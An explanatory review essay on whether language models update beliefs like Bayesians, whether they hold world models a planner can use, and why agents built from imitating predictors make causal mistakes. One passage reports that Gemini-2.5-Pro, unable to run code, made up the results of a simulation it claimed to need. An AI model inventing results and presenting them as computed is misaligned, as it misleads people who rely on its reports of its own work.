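In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list every animal, so the model keeps a list of candidates and revises it after each answer. The oracle uses the model's own probability estimates as inputs. Suppose only an otter and a brown bear remain, equally likely, and the model assigns a yes to "Does it live in water?" a probability of 0.9 for the otter and 0.3 for the bear. After a yes, the otter's probability should be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the model answers 0.95, that is inconsistent with its own estimates, whether or not those estimates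 are accurate.

ProteinWorld has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each world contains eight fictional proteins with eight hidden attributes, and six experiments that can help identify a protein. The names and numbers are new each time, so the model can't rely on memory. The prompt states the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and how each experiment works. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and a standard formula gives the probability of that reading for each protein. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another, and the experiments give noisy results that depend on several attributes at once. The probability of a result is then an average over all possible hidden values. It has no closed-form formula, so the oracle estimates it from 30,000 random samples.

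The researchers measured the KL divergence from the oracle's posterior to the model's, which heavily penalises a model for ruling out something that is still possible. They also compared the probability that the model gave to the true answer with the probability given by a second oracle, which chose its own questions or experiments. Bad updating can hurt a model twice on the second measure, because the model's current beliefs also affect which experiment it chooses next.

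Five open models played both games without reasoning: Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B. After a few pieces of evidence, all five models' probabilities were far from the oracle's posterior. At the end of both games, every model gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the second oracle did. On Twenty Questions, the weaker models' final accuracy fell to nearly zero.

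The last three of these models can also reason. When they did, their KL divergence on simple ProteinWorld was close to zero, regardless of how many of the six experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B gave the true protein as much probability as the second oracle did at every stage. In one small example with four proteins and a single reading, the correct posterior was 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643 and 0.357, a KL divergence of about 0.46 bits. With reasoning, it wrote out the formula for each protein and got both numbers right. The remaining errors in this game were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut off before the model had finished. Models also kept rechecking correct answers for thousands of tokens.

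On Twenty Questions, all three models improved with reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. This improvement is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning because Filbry and colleagues read the non-reasoning models' probabilities from their next-token predictions but asked the reasoning models to state theirs, so some of it may come from the change of method. The ProteinWorld comparison avoids this problem because every model stated its probabilities.

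### What code adds

Reasoning wasn't enough for hard ProteinWorld. The table shows Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers to one problem with four proteins, after two experiments.

| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.15 |
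| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.27 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set the problem up correctly and recognised that it needed random sampling, but it couldn't run a simulation, so it made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced uncertain attributes with their averages and wrongly gave two proteins zero probability. If we raise those zeros to one in a million, as the researchers did when scoring, the KL divergence is about 7 bits. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a correct sampling program, and the divergence fell to about 0.001 bits. Across all the hard runs, it matched the oracle on both measures.

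Only Gemini took this test with code, and only some models make up simulations. Gemma-4-31B identified that it couldn't run code and did a rough calculation instead. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their failures without code don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform. The successes are more informative because they show that even a 2025 model can turn a description of an uncertain situation into a working Bayesian calculation.

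### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Telling a model to use Bayes' rule may not make it do so consistently. The 2026 paper *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* found that, in simulated trials, large models roughly followed the Bayesian posterior, but the order of the evidence affected their verdicts even when the prompt asked for Bayesian updating.

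The main task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) is to recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, including the wrong ones. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this fine-tuning often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

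In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues compared these copies in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. With Gemma-2 9B, a 2024 model that answered without reasoning, the copy trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the copy trained on true choices. The original model was close to chance, which is 33 per cent. The first copy probably did better than the second because early in a conversation the true choice depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, whereas the program's recommendation depends only on the evidence. But the first copy was also trained to agree with the program, so the comparison favours it.

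Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a linear readout to recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the activations of both copies, and it was more accurate for the Bayesian-trained copy. To test whether each copy used these beliefs, they averaged its activations over 500 conversations in which the user had, for example, a strong preference about price. They mixed this average into its activations in other conversations and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Bayesian program's would. The Bayesian-trained copy scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52, which is about chance level. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

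They also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact expected-utility formula, which raised agreement with the Bayesian program from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayesian-trained copy and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other. The Bayesian-trained copy was therefore already using its decodable beliefs almost optimally, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The other copy failed to use some of the information it had encoded.

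This is better evidence of Bayesian beliefs than correct recommendations alone, but an average taken from users who want cheap flights may push the model towards cheap flights without changing anything that works like a probability. The edit also had to cover more than 30 tokens and eight layers to have any effect, so nobody has located a single stored posterior that the model updates.

### An explicit Bayes step against an update in words

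Real forecasters rarely have the likelihoods that ProteinWorld includes in the prompt. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, a language model rewrites short notes that contain a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy compared these written updates with applying Bayes' rule explicitly to the same search results.

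For the explicit version, Gemini-3-Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. With *r*₁ and *r*₀ for the two ratings at step *t*, the agent's log-odds after *T* steps were

$$\operatorname{logit} b_T = \operatorname{logit} b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{r_1(t)+0.5}{r_0(t)+0.5}$$

where *b*₀ is the starting probability and *α* reduces the weight of each piece of evidence. Without it, three articles that repeat one report would count as three independent reports. With *α* = 0.35, ratings of 8 and 5 move a forecast of 0.50 only to 0.54.

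Murphy scored the forecasts on 80 past questions using an index on which perfect forecasts get 100 and constant forecasts of 0.5 get 50.

| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Starting probability only | 63.08 |
| Bayes' rule on raw search results | 63.11 |
| Bayes' rule on summaries, with earlier notes and summaries as context | 65.73 |
| Update in words | 70.38 |

The explicit versions did worse even though Murphy chose the best *α* for each one on these same 80 questions. For the raw search results, the best value was 0.05, so the evidence had almost no effect in that version. Typicality ratings are only rough substitutes for likelihoods, so the result doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself. Exact calculation does better when the likelihoods are good, as in ProteinWorld, but when they are poor, a model's overall judgement can be more accurate than a formula built from its separate ratings.

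### Does calculating a posterior amount to having a belief?

A sceptic can accept the ProteinWorld results and still deny that the models have Bayesian beliefs, because the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods. A statistician can calculate a posterior from a prior they think is absurd. Rewording a question or adding an irrelevant remark also shouldn't change a belief. If a model gives a Democratic victory 50 per cent in one conversation and a non-Democratic victory 55 per cent in the next, it is hard to say whether it believes the chance of a Democratic victory is 50 or 45 per cent. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs.

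On the opposing view, beliefs are identified by what they do. Betz and Richardson (2023) argue in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained models hold degrees of belief that they can revise rationally. Their T5 models, trained on artificial texts, were inconsistent at first but became more coherent after further training on texts the models had generated. Someone who works out the odds on paper normally comes to believe the answer, and a model's reasoning could shape its beliefs in the same way. On this view, a model's beliefs belong to a single conversation, since nothing carries over to the next one unless developers add a memory, and its answers within a conversation are mostly consistent.

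Coherence within a conversation is weak evidence that a model holds a stable set of beliefs, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can subtract it from 1 to get the probability that the event won't happen. Potash used separate calls, which prevent this, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were still nearly coherent. But each call included all the evidence, so the models may have repeated the same calculation each time. That would show that they calculate reliably, but not that they hold stable beliefs about, say, the next election.

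*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, another 2026 paper, concludes that coherence can come in degrees. It estimated probabilities from models' internal representations and found that these probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments. By that standard, the case for Bayesian beliefs is strongest for the Bayesian-trained flight model, though only about flights. For the general reasoning models, the case for Bayesian *inference* is strong, but the case for Bayesian beliefs is weaker. Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states is a separate question.

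Reasoning also helps a model draw conclusions from evidence it already has. An ideal Bayesian agent would not need this help, because it has already worked out everything that follows from its evidence. One of Murphy's forecasts was about whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The agent kept its probability at 0.65 through several searches, then lowered it to 0.28 at the final step without finding anything new. It had combined earlier clues that the site used fixed map images, which take years to replace. The name did not appear in time, so the lower probability was more accurate.

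## Does a language model contain a world model that a planner can use?

A planner needs to know what each available action would lead to, including actions that nobody has taken in that situation. A model can predict text accurately without knowing this. Networks trained on random board games learn to track the board, but networks trained on efficient taxi routes fail when the route changes. Language models used as simulators can write a convincing next observation while getting the underlying state wrong, although training or grounding them in real interactions helps a lot.

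### What a planner has to predict

In the definition set out by *From Tokens to States* (2026), a world model has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution and a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A planner asks for the result of an action, imagines another action in the resulting state, and repeats this before doing anything. It therefore needs an estimate that satisfies

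$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) \approx T(s' \mid s, a)$$

for every state it may imagine and every action it may consider. The states can leave out a great deal. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, a world model has to capture only what matters for its purpose, so a route planner can ignore the colour of the houses. But it has to be right about bad actions too, because the planner relies on the predictions to reject them.

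Log loss barely enforces this, because errors on rare cases hardly change the average, as Li and Teng's bad predictor showed. If only ten in a million drivers at a junction turn left, into a dead end, a network that wrongly predicts a through road there has only a slightly higher average loss. If nobody ever turned left, the mistake wouldn't raise the loss. But a planner that mistook the left turn for a short cut would choose it every time.

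A predictor can almost always give a possible next step and still have no model of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet all seven moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. A predictor whose next steps were always exactly right would have recovered the rules, but one that is nearly perfect can still be arbitrarily far from them.

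### Board states inside game-playing networks

The best evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million random legal games. It received only the list of squares played, never the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't memorised the games.

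They then trained a small second network to read the board from the Transformer's activations. At best, this readout got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the same readout on an untrained Transformer. To test whether the Transformer used this information, they altered its activations until the readout showed one disc differently, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the usual readout of hidden Markov states failed this test.

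Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler, linear readout also works, because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than its colour. With discs labelled this way, the readout got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, and adding a fixed vector to the activations was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. But in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, so it may also have a shortcut for crowded boards that doesn't use the full board.

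A network trained on real chess games contains similar representations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, recovered the board state from the network's activations and edited it. Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict their moves. Adding a "skill" vector to the activations raised the network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

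A planner also needs transitions, meaning how each move changes the board. For Othello, we can append a hypothetical move to the game and read off the new board, but this works only if the network handles moves that players rarely make. Vafa and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the predicted moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random games include every kind of legal move, most of which experts avoid.

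### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on the streets of Manhattan, a network of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 one-way links. They trained Transformers on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained shortest routes, another shortest routes under randomly altered street lengths, and a third random walks.

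All three networks scored very well on ordinary measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, and a linear readout identified the current junction at least 91 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same junction with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is also legal after the other. The table gives the networks' scores on this consistency test and the share of journeys they completed legally when the researchers replaced some of their turns with random legal ones.

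| Training routes | Consistency (true map = 1) | No turns replaced | 1% replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone don't explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct directions gave a much more accurate map.

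But the random-walk network still rerouted successfully in 97 per cent of journeys when half its turns were replaced. The consistency test is strict, because it counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a single mismatched continuation fails a pair. A planner could work with less consistency than the test requires. The variety of the training routes seems to matter more. The random-walk network also had more data, but the network trained on altered street lengths had the same 1.5 billion parameters and 14 times as much text as the shortest-route network, and it handled detours no better.

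The same study tested language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, which predates today's reasoning models, solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its judgements about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21 for consistency.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity that governs them. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The true force is proportional to the product of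 the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure found the correct law every time when the predictor was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers also fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. When a network's board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct board. This suggests that the networks keep the information required to predict the next token and may discard other differences between states. They can still learn something about the board. On a new task, judging which colour had more discs, the pretrained Transformer was 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.4 per cent for one with the same fine-tuning but no pretraining.

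Three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave mostly poor force estimates in a small test. Each model was given a planet's path and ten force values and had to estimate the remaining values. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, so the result reflects how well the models inferred the task as well as their knowledge of gravity.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit failure to the network's design. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. With 100 past positions as input, the network's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998) and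 the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

So an accurate predictor may hold a coherent model that differs from the one researchers looked for. The ellipse network predicted orbits better. The difference matters for planning because an ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions gives its future path if nothing disturbs it, but not its path if a rocket pushed it. Someone who knows the force law can add the rocket's thrust and calculate the new path. Neither study included any actions, and Liu and colleagues relied on linear readouts without testing whether the network used the information those readouts recovered.

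### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment.

Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. We ask the agent to press a red or blue button, then pull the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *k* times. A perfect agent presses blue when *k* is 29 or less and red when *k* is 30 or more. By varying *k* and finding where the agent changes buttons, we learn that the probability is about 0.3 without pulling the lever ourselves.

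The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* successive steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

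Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error limit is 0.24 when *n* = 11 and 0.07 when *n* = 101. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps still has to encode the same probability to within 0.07. For a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the limit at *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

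Current language-model agents don't meet all these conditions. They can delete files that nobody can restore, and the websites they use change. They also see only part of the state and usually choose actions with some randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state and chooses without randomness. For agents that choose randomly, the proof requires a success rate above half the best possible rate, and the error limit is looser.

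The competence condition is harder to satisfy. Benchmarks usually report average success on ordinary tasks, which doesn't guarantee a minimum level of success on every long goal, including odd ones like "open the door at most 30 times". The taxi networks, for example, were excellent at one kind of goal but had an incoherent map. The method can still work without this guarantee. In a random environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues tested an agent that failed completely at some goals, and they still recovered the transitions accurately when its average performance on long goals was good. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments as large as the web.

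Richens and colleagues add that the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A separate planner would also need a practical way to extract it.

### Language models as simulators

The direct approach is to describe a situation and an action to a language model and have it write what happens next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists several systems, including WebDreamer and WMA, that plan actions on websites by having a language model predict the page that would follow each click.

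*EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well models predict the result of a single action. Seven models, with reasoning switched off, received the current state, an action and the program code for that action, and had to predict the message the environment would return and the new state. On steps that changed the state, GPT-5.4 got 75.7 per cent of the messages right but only 22.7 per cent of the states. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 72.7 and 22.7 per cent, and no model got more than 23 per cent of the states right. Reasoning might help considerably, since the task amounts to working through a short program line by line, but the benchmark did not measure that.

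A wrong state can go unnoticed for many steps. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) had an agent complete tasks inside a simulator, then replayed its actions in the real environment. The tasks came from ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text, and SciWorld, which has simple science experiments. The table compares the paper's own simulator, Trace2Env, with a language model that was only prompted to act as the environment.

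| Environment | Simulator | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% |

The prompted model would predict an effect for an action that the real environment ignores, then keep its later predictions consistent with that error until the simulated agent succeeded. A planner that compared plans by their simulated success would therefore have favored those simulated by the prompted model, even though it was the worse simulator.

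Simulators trained on records of real interactions stay accurate for longer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) trained two kinds of simulator on nine text environments. The masked diffusion models passed 96.8 per cent of checks on the state in the first five turns and 91.7 per cent after turn 25. Ordinary language models, which write one token after another, passed 96.1 and 89.4 per cent. The decline is slow, but small error rates add up, as they did over long runs of coin flips. If errors occurred independently on 4 per cent of turns, only 36 per cent of 25-turn runs would be free of mistakes. Not every mistake spoils a plan, though, and small agents that practised in these simulators improved by up to 47 percentage points in real environments.

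How far ahead a simulator stays accurate also depends on the environment and the agent. In *From Word to World* (2025), trained simulators stayed consistent over long runs in structured environments but drifted in open-ended ones. Starting a run from real search results raised consistency from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent with GPT-4o as the agent. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, consistency was often below 70 per cent, because its odd choices led to situations outside the simulator's training data. A planner that explores unusual actions would have the same problem.

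Agents may also make poor use of a world model. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could consult a world model at any time, and those that consulted it more succeeded less often. This may be partly because agents consult it more on harder tasks.

### Writing the world model down

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that models of language are enough. He argues that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world, estimate what actions would do and choose among them. Mice do this with small brains and no language. Developers of language models start instead from patterns in data and hope that world models will emerge, which Tenenbaum thinks explains the models' uneven abilities. For example, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest in December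 2025 but less than 75 per cent on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders.

Uneven scores are weak evidence about world models, because a system can have an excellent model of one domain and none of another. The Othello networks show that learning patterns can produce a world model. However, the taxi networks and drifting simulators support Tenenbaum's narrower complaint that what networks learn this way generalises unpredictably beyond the training data.

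Tenenbaum would use language models to translate a description into a probabilistic program, an explicit model of the situation that includes its uncertainties. Standard Bayesian methods would then perform inference on that program. This resembles the ProteinWorld experiment, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the Bayesian oracle once it could write and run code. But the prompt in that experiment specified the whole world, while in most real situations the modeller has to decide what to include.

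*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether language models can write such explicit models themselves. For games, nearly all the generated models ran, but only 28 of the 134 valid ones exactly matched the reference's structure; the others usually had extra structure. For open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a working model in all 27 attempts, while three other language models each did so in 16 or 17.

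A world model that differs from the reference isn't always wrong. On some games all five language models departed from the reference, probably because the same description can reasonably be formalised in several ways. The choice of formalisation can still change what a planner does. In the open-ended cases, 10 of the 11 world models written by Claude included chance events, compared with 1 of the 11 written by GPT-5.6 Sol. A planner using a model without chance events has no reason to spend resources on gathering information or guarding against bad luck.

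## What goes wrong when a predictor's own actions are read as evidence?

A perfect Bayesian predictor can still make a poor agent. The simplest way to get actions from a predictor is to have it predict what a successful person would do next, and then do that. Even if every prediction is correct, the predictor can treat its own actions as evidence about facts it hasn't observed, and it can avoid a good plan because the people in its training data rarely managed to finish it. In theory, training the predictor on the results of its own actions removes both problems, but the evidence from language models is more mixed.

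### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose 90 per cent of drivers take the main road to work and arrive on time half the time, while 10 per cent take a back road and arrive on time 80 per cent of the time. Then 45 per cent of all drivers arrive on time by the main road and 8 per cent by the back road. If we tell a predictor that a driver arrived on time, it should give the main road a probability of 45/53, or about 85 per cent. But someone who wants to arrive on time should probably take the back road.

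The predictor reports P(*a* | success), the probability of an action given that it succeeded. An agent needs the action with the highest P(success | do(*a*)), where do(*a*) means that the agent sets the action itself, whatever would normally have caused it. Bayes' rule shows how the two differ:

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)}{P(\text{success})}$$

The factor P(*a*) favours common actions, which is why the main road came out ahead. The other difference is between conditioning on *a*, which includes what the action reveals about its causes, and intervening with do(*a*), which does not. Perhaps the drivers who take the back road are cautious people who also leave home early. Seeing someone on the back road is then evidence that they left early, and leaving early accounts for part of these drivers' 80 per cent success rate. A late riser who switches to the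 back road won't get the same benefit.

### The stock trader

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a predictor makes this mistake about its own behaviour if it conditions on the actions it has generated. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the mistake with a stock trader. A share is equally likely to rise or fall, and an expert knows which will happen. The expert buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but the records omit what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert buys half the time and that every trade makes a profit.

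Now let the model trade. It buys or sells at random, since it has no idea which way the price will go. Once it has bought, it predicts a profit with certainty, because a profit followed every purchase in the records. The true probability is 0.5. If *θ* is the hidden direction of the price, the two calculations are

$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{buy}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta \mid \text{buy}) = 1$$

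$$P(\text{profit} \mid \text{do(buy)}) = \sum_\theta P(\text{profit} \mid \theta, \text{buy})\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

They differ only in the last factor. The first treats the purchase as evidence that the price will rise, while the second leaves the probability of a rise at 0.5. The first calculation's error is called self-delusion. It differs from the delusion box, in which an agent chooses to feed itself false observations. A larger model or more records of the expert would not correct self-delusion, because the prediction is right about the expert.

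Real outcomes don't necessarily correct the error either. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model imitating an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Each time the model plays a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, change by these factors:

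| How the model treats its own choice | After a win | After a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning | × 18 | × 2 |
| Intervening | × 3 | × 1/3 |

The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, so a model that conditions on its own choice of a machine multiplies the correct update factor by six. Even a loss then raises the machine's probability of being the best, from 0.2 to 0.33 after one loss on its first play, when it should have fallen to 0.08. In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays, the conditioning model mostly played a wrong machine. The intervening model had settled on the best machine by the end of each of its three runs.

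Language models face the same difficulty because people write with knowledge that their text doesn't show. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually have a reason, so the model then predicts the rest of the text as if its guess were a fact. If the prompt had named the author, the model would have had nothing to infer and the delusion would not have occurred. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible wherever the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

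Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have the expert say, at every step, what they would do in the model's position. The model is trained to predict the expert's choice, but the interaction continues with the model's own. The model then learns not to treat its own past actions as the expert's. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout. Recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

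### The three-card game

The second fault, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, can occur without any hidden facts about the world. In their example, a player plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability 1/2 whatever the other cards are. Every other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds, but suppose a model has learned from players who chose every card at random.

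A random player who starts with a diamond wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has probability 1/4. So the probability that a winner started with a diamond is

$$P(\diamondsuit \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it always took the most likely move, it would always start with a heart and win half its games. But if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds. The model's first move reflects how badly random players would play after a diamond, even though the model itself would play perfectly from there.

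To fix this, the calculation has to treat the first card as an intervention and also include the model's own later choices. Those choices matter because P(win | do(♦)) is 1/4 if a random player finishes the game and 1 if the model does. AIXI avoids the problem because each later max in its formula stands for a choice that AIXI itself will make.

The fault gets worse as plans get longer. If the player needed 20 diamonds in a row instead of three, only about one winner in 262,000 would have started with a diamond.

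### Retraining on the model's own play

Suppose the model now plays many games and is retrained to imitate only the ones it wins. It always wins when it starts with a diamond, and wins half the time when it starts with a heart. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

| Player | Probability of starting with a diamond | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- |
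| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model imitating their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy. In a game with one move, the probability of action *a* after *k* rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)^k$$

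where *π*₀(*a*) is its starting probability. Any action with less than the best success rate eventually vanishes. For longer games, the proof works backwards. The last moves become optimal first, and earlier moves are then followed by good play. It makes these assumptions:

- The game has finitely many states, actions and steps, and always starts from the same state.
- The model sees the state, and its starting policy gives every action some probability.
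- Success is all or nothing and depends only on how the game ends.
- Each retraining reproduces the winners' behaviour exactly.

The last assumption requires unlimited games, and convergence can be slow even then. If one action succeeds 51 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, the odds of the first relative to the second take 35 rounds to double. In the 20-diamond game, the model would need 18 retrainings to reach even odds, and finite data might never include a win that started with a diamond.

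In theory, retraining the model once on the results of its own actions can correct self-delusion. Half of its random purchases lose money, so the retrained model predicts a profit after a purchase with probability 0.5. This time the training data must include losing trades, because a profit still follows every purchase in a set of only profitable trades. The hidden fact must also be drawn afresh, independently of the model's action, and the records must contain real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on a model's own text alone will only confirm its delusions.

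Losing the delusion doesn't give the model the expert's knowledge, as Douglas and colleagues' padlock experiment shows. Of the padlock's 15 switches, ten had the same correct setting in every game and five had settings that changed at random. Experts who knew the whole code provided the training games, so a small Transformer learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had opened. Its predictions became much more accurate, with the KL divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true one falling from 1.39 to 0.18. But its search barely improved. It opened the lock in 17.1 per cent of games, up from 16.3 per cent, which is roughly what it would achieve by trying five of the 32 possible combinations of the random switches.

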